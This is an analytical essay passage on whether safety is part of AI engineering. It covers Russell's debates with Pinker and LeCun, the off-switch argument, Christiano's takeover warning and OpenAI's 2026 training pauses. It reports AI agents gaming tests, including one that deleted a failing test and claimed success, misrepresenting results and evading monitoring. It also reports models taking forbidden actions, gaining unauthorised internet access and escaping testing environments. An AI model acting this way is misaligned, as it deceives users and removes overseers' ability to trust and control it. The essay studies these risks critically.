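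Some results suggest that Russell's economic incentive has some effect. Google's newer Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, which scored 14.1%. But even an agent that rarely cheats can be likely to do so at least once over many tasks. If it cheats in 0.8% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. A low score on one test also does not mean that a model is aligned. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) found that an earlier model in the Astra line took forbidden actions more often than its predecessors.

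Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software for people. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each appeared in about 2 per cent of sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Most sessions contained nothing so serious, which helps explain why people keep using these agents.

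It is harder to establish whether the harm cancels the benefit. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose agents misbehaved. It rates about 79 per cent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. They still suggest that present harms are far from cancelling the benefits, so the weak reading depends mainly on what more capable systems will do.

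### High scores instead of help

Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF at OpenAI, thinks those systems are close. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave the same reason for concern, which is that training rewards a model for a high score instead of teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the grading.

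The problem comes from how reinforcement learning works. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, the model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the moves in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can discover strategies that no person showed it, but training can only favour what the reward function scores highly. Suppose a programming agent gets a point whenever all the tests pass. It can earn the point by repairing the program or by deleting the failing test, and training reinforces both unless the scoring detects the deletion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that this kind of training is the main reason models come to aim at satisfying the grader. It cites earlier work in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned more about the grader as training went on.

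Christiano's warning is incompatible with the strong reading, because a system that didn't work could not take over. It is the most extreme form of the weak reading, in which the harm would cancel every benefit at once. It also complicates the lesson of InstructGPT, because the method that made a small model more useful than a much larger one rewards answers that people like, and people can like an answer that is wrong or conceals something.

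His forecast is one expert's judgement, and the evidence of cheating supports the mechanism much better than the date. But the mechanism alone is a problem for anyone who relies on Russell's economic incentive. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known cheats to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Over those generations, customers would see products that cheat less and less, and would have little reason to demand more.

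## Whether safety is every AI researcher's job

If customers are unlikely to demand much more alignment than they already get, AI researchers need another reason to work on it. Russell wants that reason to be a professional standard by which a capable machine with the wrong objective counts as a bad machine. Read this way, the fusion comparison is a claim about how a field should define its work, and it doesn't depend on whether an AI system behaves like a plasma.

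### Bridges that don't fall down

Russell also makes this claim by comparing AI with civil engineering. In the slides for a talk called *Provably Beneficial AI*, he asks whether AI researchers can change how they define their field. He notes that civil engineers say they design bridges, and feel no need to add "that don't fall down". The slides are undated, but they mention the research centre he opened at Berkeley in 2016, so they are later than the *Science* interview. He also uses the fusion comparison in them, again to answer the charge of Luddism. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind has similarly argued that robustness is an integral part of building AI, as it is of building bridges.

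Bridges suit this argument better than fusion in one respect, because a weak bridge can carry traffic for years, so civil engineers could neglect safety for a while and still get paid. Training, building codes and the threat of lawsuits stop them. Russell wants AI researchers to acquire a similar discipline, so he told *Science* that universities should teach it.

### Replacing the standard model

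In his IEEE article, Russell calls the standard model "simply bad engineering" and says that researchers must replace it. His slides give the replacement as three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

A machine that follows these principles has a reason to ask questions before it acts, and its owner has a reason to teach it. The machine also has a reason to let people switch it off, and Russell cites a theorem to this effect. In the basic argument, a robot is considering an action but does not know *U*, the action's value to its owner. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it waits, and the owner stops it whenever *U* is negative, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower.

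For example, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A robot that was sure of *U* would gain nothing by waiting.

The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the right decision with probability *p*, waiting is worth 12*p* − 4, so the robot does better to ignore the owner if *p* is below two thirds. Russell acknowledges in the slides that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and gives this as a reason for working hard.

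Under the standard model, a better optimiser does more damage with a wrong objective. Russell wants instead to define a formal problem, assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that people are better off with the machine than without it. Safety would then be part of what the machine is good at. But in the slides this result is only a "desired theorem", and he plans to make the theory gradually more realistic.

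In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell says he wants to show that his approach is both powerful and safe, and so draw effort away from the "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems" of the big technology firms. Until someone shows this, researchers who accept his criticism have no competitive alternative to build, whereas civil engineers can condemn a bad bridge partly because they know how to build a good one.

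### Pinker's reply

Steven Pinker accepts Russell's remark about bridges but draws the opposite conclusion. He quoted it to Russell in June 2020 during a Future of Life Institute podcast debate, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), and argued that engineers already build safety in. Nobody designs a car only to get from A to B as fast as possible, he said, because cars also need brakes and a catalytic converter. He thought a system that flooded a town because its only goal was to regulate the water behind a dam would be a stupid product, and he saw no need to warn engineers against making it. He considered avoiding such failures an ordinary part of building AI.

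Russell replied that adding goals doesn't solve the problem. However many goals the designers write down, they combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave something out. Nobody lists the colour of the sky among the things people value, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He didn't trust testing to catch every mistake either. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault in its arithmetic.

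Russell also disputed Pinker's idea of a safety culture. In his view, such a culture consists of people pointing out how a design could fail, for example by asking what would happen if a reactor's molten sodium touched water. He compared keeping quiet about such failures to the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. In the IEEE article he had written that with AI "the standard model is the failure mode", so his warning applies to most of the field, not just a few careless designers. He includes himself, since the first three editions of his textbook taught the standard model.

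Russell has the stronger argument here. Civil engineers can leave "that don't fall down" unsaid because earlier engineers studied collapses and wrote the lessons into codes. Pinker assumes that AI researchers have reached the same point. Russell mentioned a letter from a former president of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, saying that five years earlier everyone had thought Russell was nuts, but he had been right. One friendly letter is limited evidence, but it suggests that many researchers did not see alignment as intrinsic to AI in 2015 and that warnings changed some of their minds.

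Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the AI community's common sense. He still thought that speculation about human extinction went well beyond ordinary engineering, and he worried that it would absorb clever people needed to work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two were closer on the likelihood of extinction than they sounded. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because he expected early warnings, after which people would restrict the technology or learn to make it safe.

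### LeCun's jet engines

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, also thinks that engineers make a technology safe as they design it. In his best-known comparison, quoted in Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930, before turbojets existed, how to make a turbojet safe. Engineers eventually made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects the same to happen with AI. TechSpot credits the remark to the BBC and places it a few weeks after Hinton left Google, so it dates from about June 2023.

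In a longer interview that year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he moved the comparison to 1960. He said that expecting the first superintelligent system to escape control at once is like imagining that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it untested and hope it didn't blow up. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during that process.

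LeCun and Russell both treat safety as part of engineering, but they disagree about whether trial and error will be enough. Aircraft engineers could learn from each crash because a crash leaves the rest of the world intact, but the failures Russell fears might not. LeCun's comparison only works if the early failures of very capable AI are small enough to learn from, which is the point in dispute. Russell expects early warnings, which gives LeCun some support, provided that developers act on them in time. However, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly for safety to take care of itself, even though safety will become critical to usefulness as AI systems act more independently.

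They also disagree about the remedy. LeCun told TIME that he would hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails, and he thought designing them was somewhat like designing laws for people. By Russell's argument, this repeats the mistake of the standard model, because the designers still have to think of everything that matters in advance. People find loopholes in laws too, but legislators usually have time to close them.

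Neither Russell nor LeCun likes the way the industry now builds AI. In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and complains that language models rely on fine-tuning (further training) instead. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he thinks the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating. That pressure to conform would also be an obstacle to Russell's proposal.

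LeCun sees no cause for special alarm about AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he agrees that there are real dangers to deal with but predicts that new designs will be much more controllable. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that even if AI systems become better than people at scientific research, "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves. This explains why people would want to stay in charge, but does not show that they could.

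### The case for specialists

A profession can treat safety as everyone's job and still employ specialists. Civil engineering has people whose job is to make sure bridges stay up. After several steel bridges collapsed during construction around 1970, the British authorities began requiring independent checks of major designs. ITER's builders likewise answer to France's nuclear safety authority, although every plasma physicist on the project already cares about confinement.

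There are similar reasons to have safety specialists in AI. A safety team with its own budget can keep working when a product deadline approaches, and if it is independent of the product team, its members can report bad news without risking their careers. Specialists can also work on problems that ordinary development neglects because no customer has encountered them yet. For example, no company needed the off-switch theorem for its products in 2016.

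Russell founded a specialised centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In his slides, he describes it as a way to reorient "the general thrust of AI research", so he evidently hopes that specialists can change what other AI researchers do.

The danger of having alignment specialists is that everyone else may use them as an excuse to ignore the problem. A team that trains a model for capability may leave its colleagues to correct a nearly finished system. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, would spread the responsibility more widely than Russell does. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2026) summary, he argues that the term "AI safety" wrongly implies that AI is a whole system rather than a component of one, and that people should build safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe. This is good advice for a hospital that adds a language model to its software,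 but it offers less protection against an AI agent that looks for ways around the rest of the system.

There appears to be no reliable recent figure for the share of AI research that goes into safety, and one would be hard to produce because some work could count as either safety or capability research. For example, the human feedback that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT made the model both better behaved and more useful. If the field fully adopted Russell's definition, asking for this share would make as little sense as asking what share of bridge design goes into keeping bridges up.

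### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how far one leading developer has made safety part of its research. In July, an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might have reached the top level of the company's scale for dangerous cyber capabilities. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

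A month later, OpenAI's monitors found that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

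OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

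OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

Some of this safety work is part of the research itself. Researchers who must document the risks before continuing a training run have to consider them while the system is still being developed. OpenAI treated unauthorised behaviour as a product defect when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. It also has teams of its own models try to break through its barriers, which is a systematic search for failures of the kind Russell described to Pinker. The August plan also included more alignment research.

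However, most of the research-stage safeguards EconoTimes describes are checks around the model that restrict what it can reach, monitor what it does and stop it if necessary. OpenAI also tests whether a model follows the intended behaviour before staff use it outside the research environment. Barriers and monitors are useful whatever objective a model has learned, so they resemble ITER's barriers against tritium leaks more than its magnetic field. OpenAI had to pause training to improve its safeguards, which shows that training could run without adequate ones, whereas a fusion reactor cannot run without confinement.

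OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes a similar distinction. A model whose capabilities reach the level it calls High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the next level, Critical, must also have them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. This gives safety specialists a formal role, but much less independence than an outside engineer who checks a bridge. California wants a court to impose safeguards on the company. On the day OpenAI published its November account, EconoTimes reported that the state had sued it over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments.
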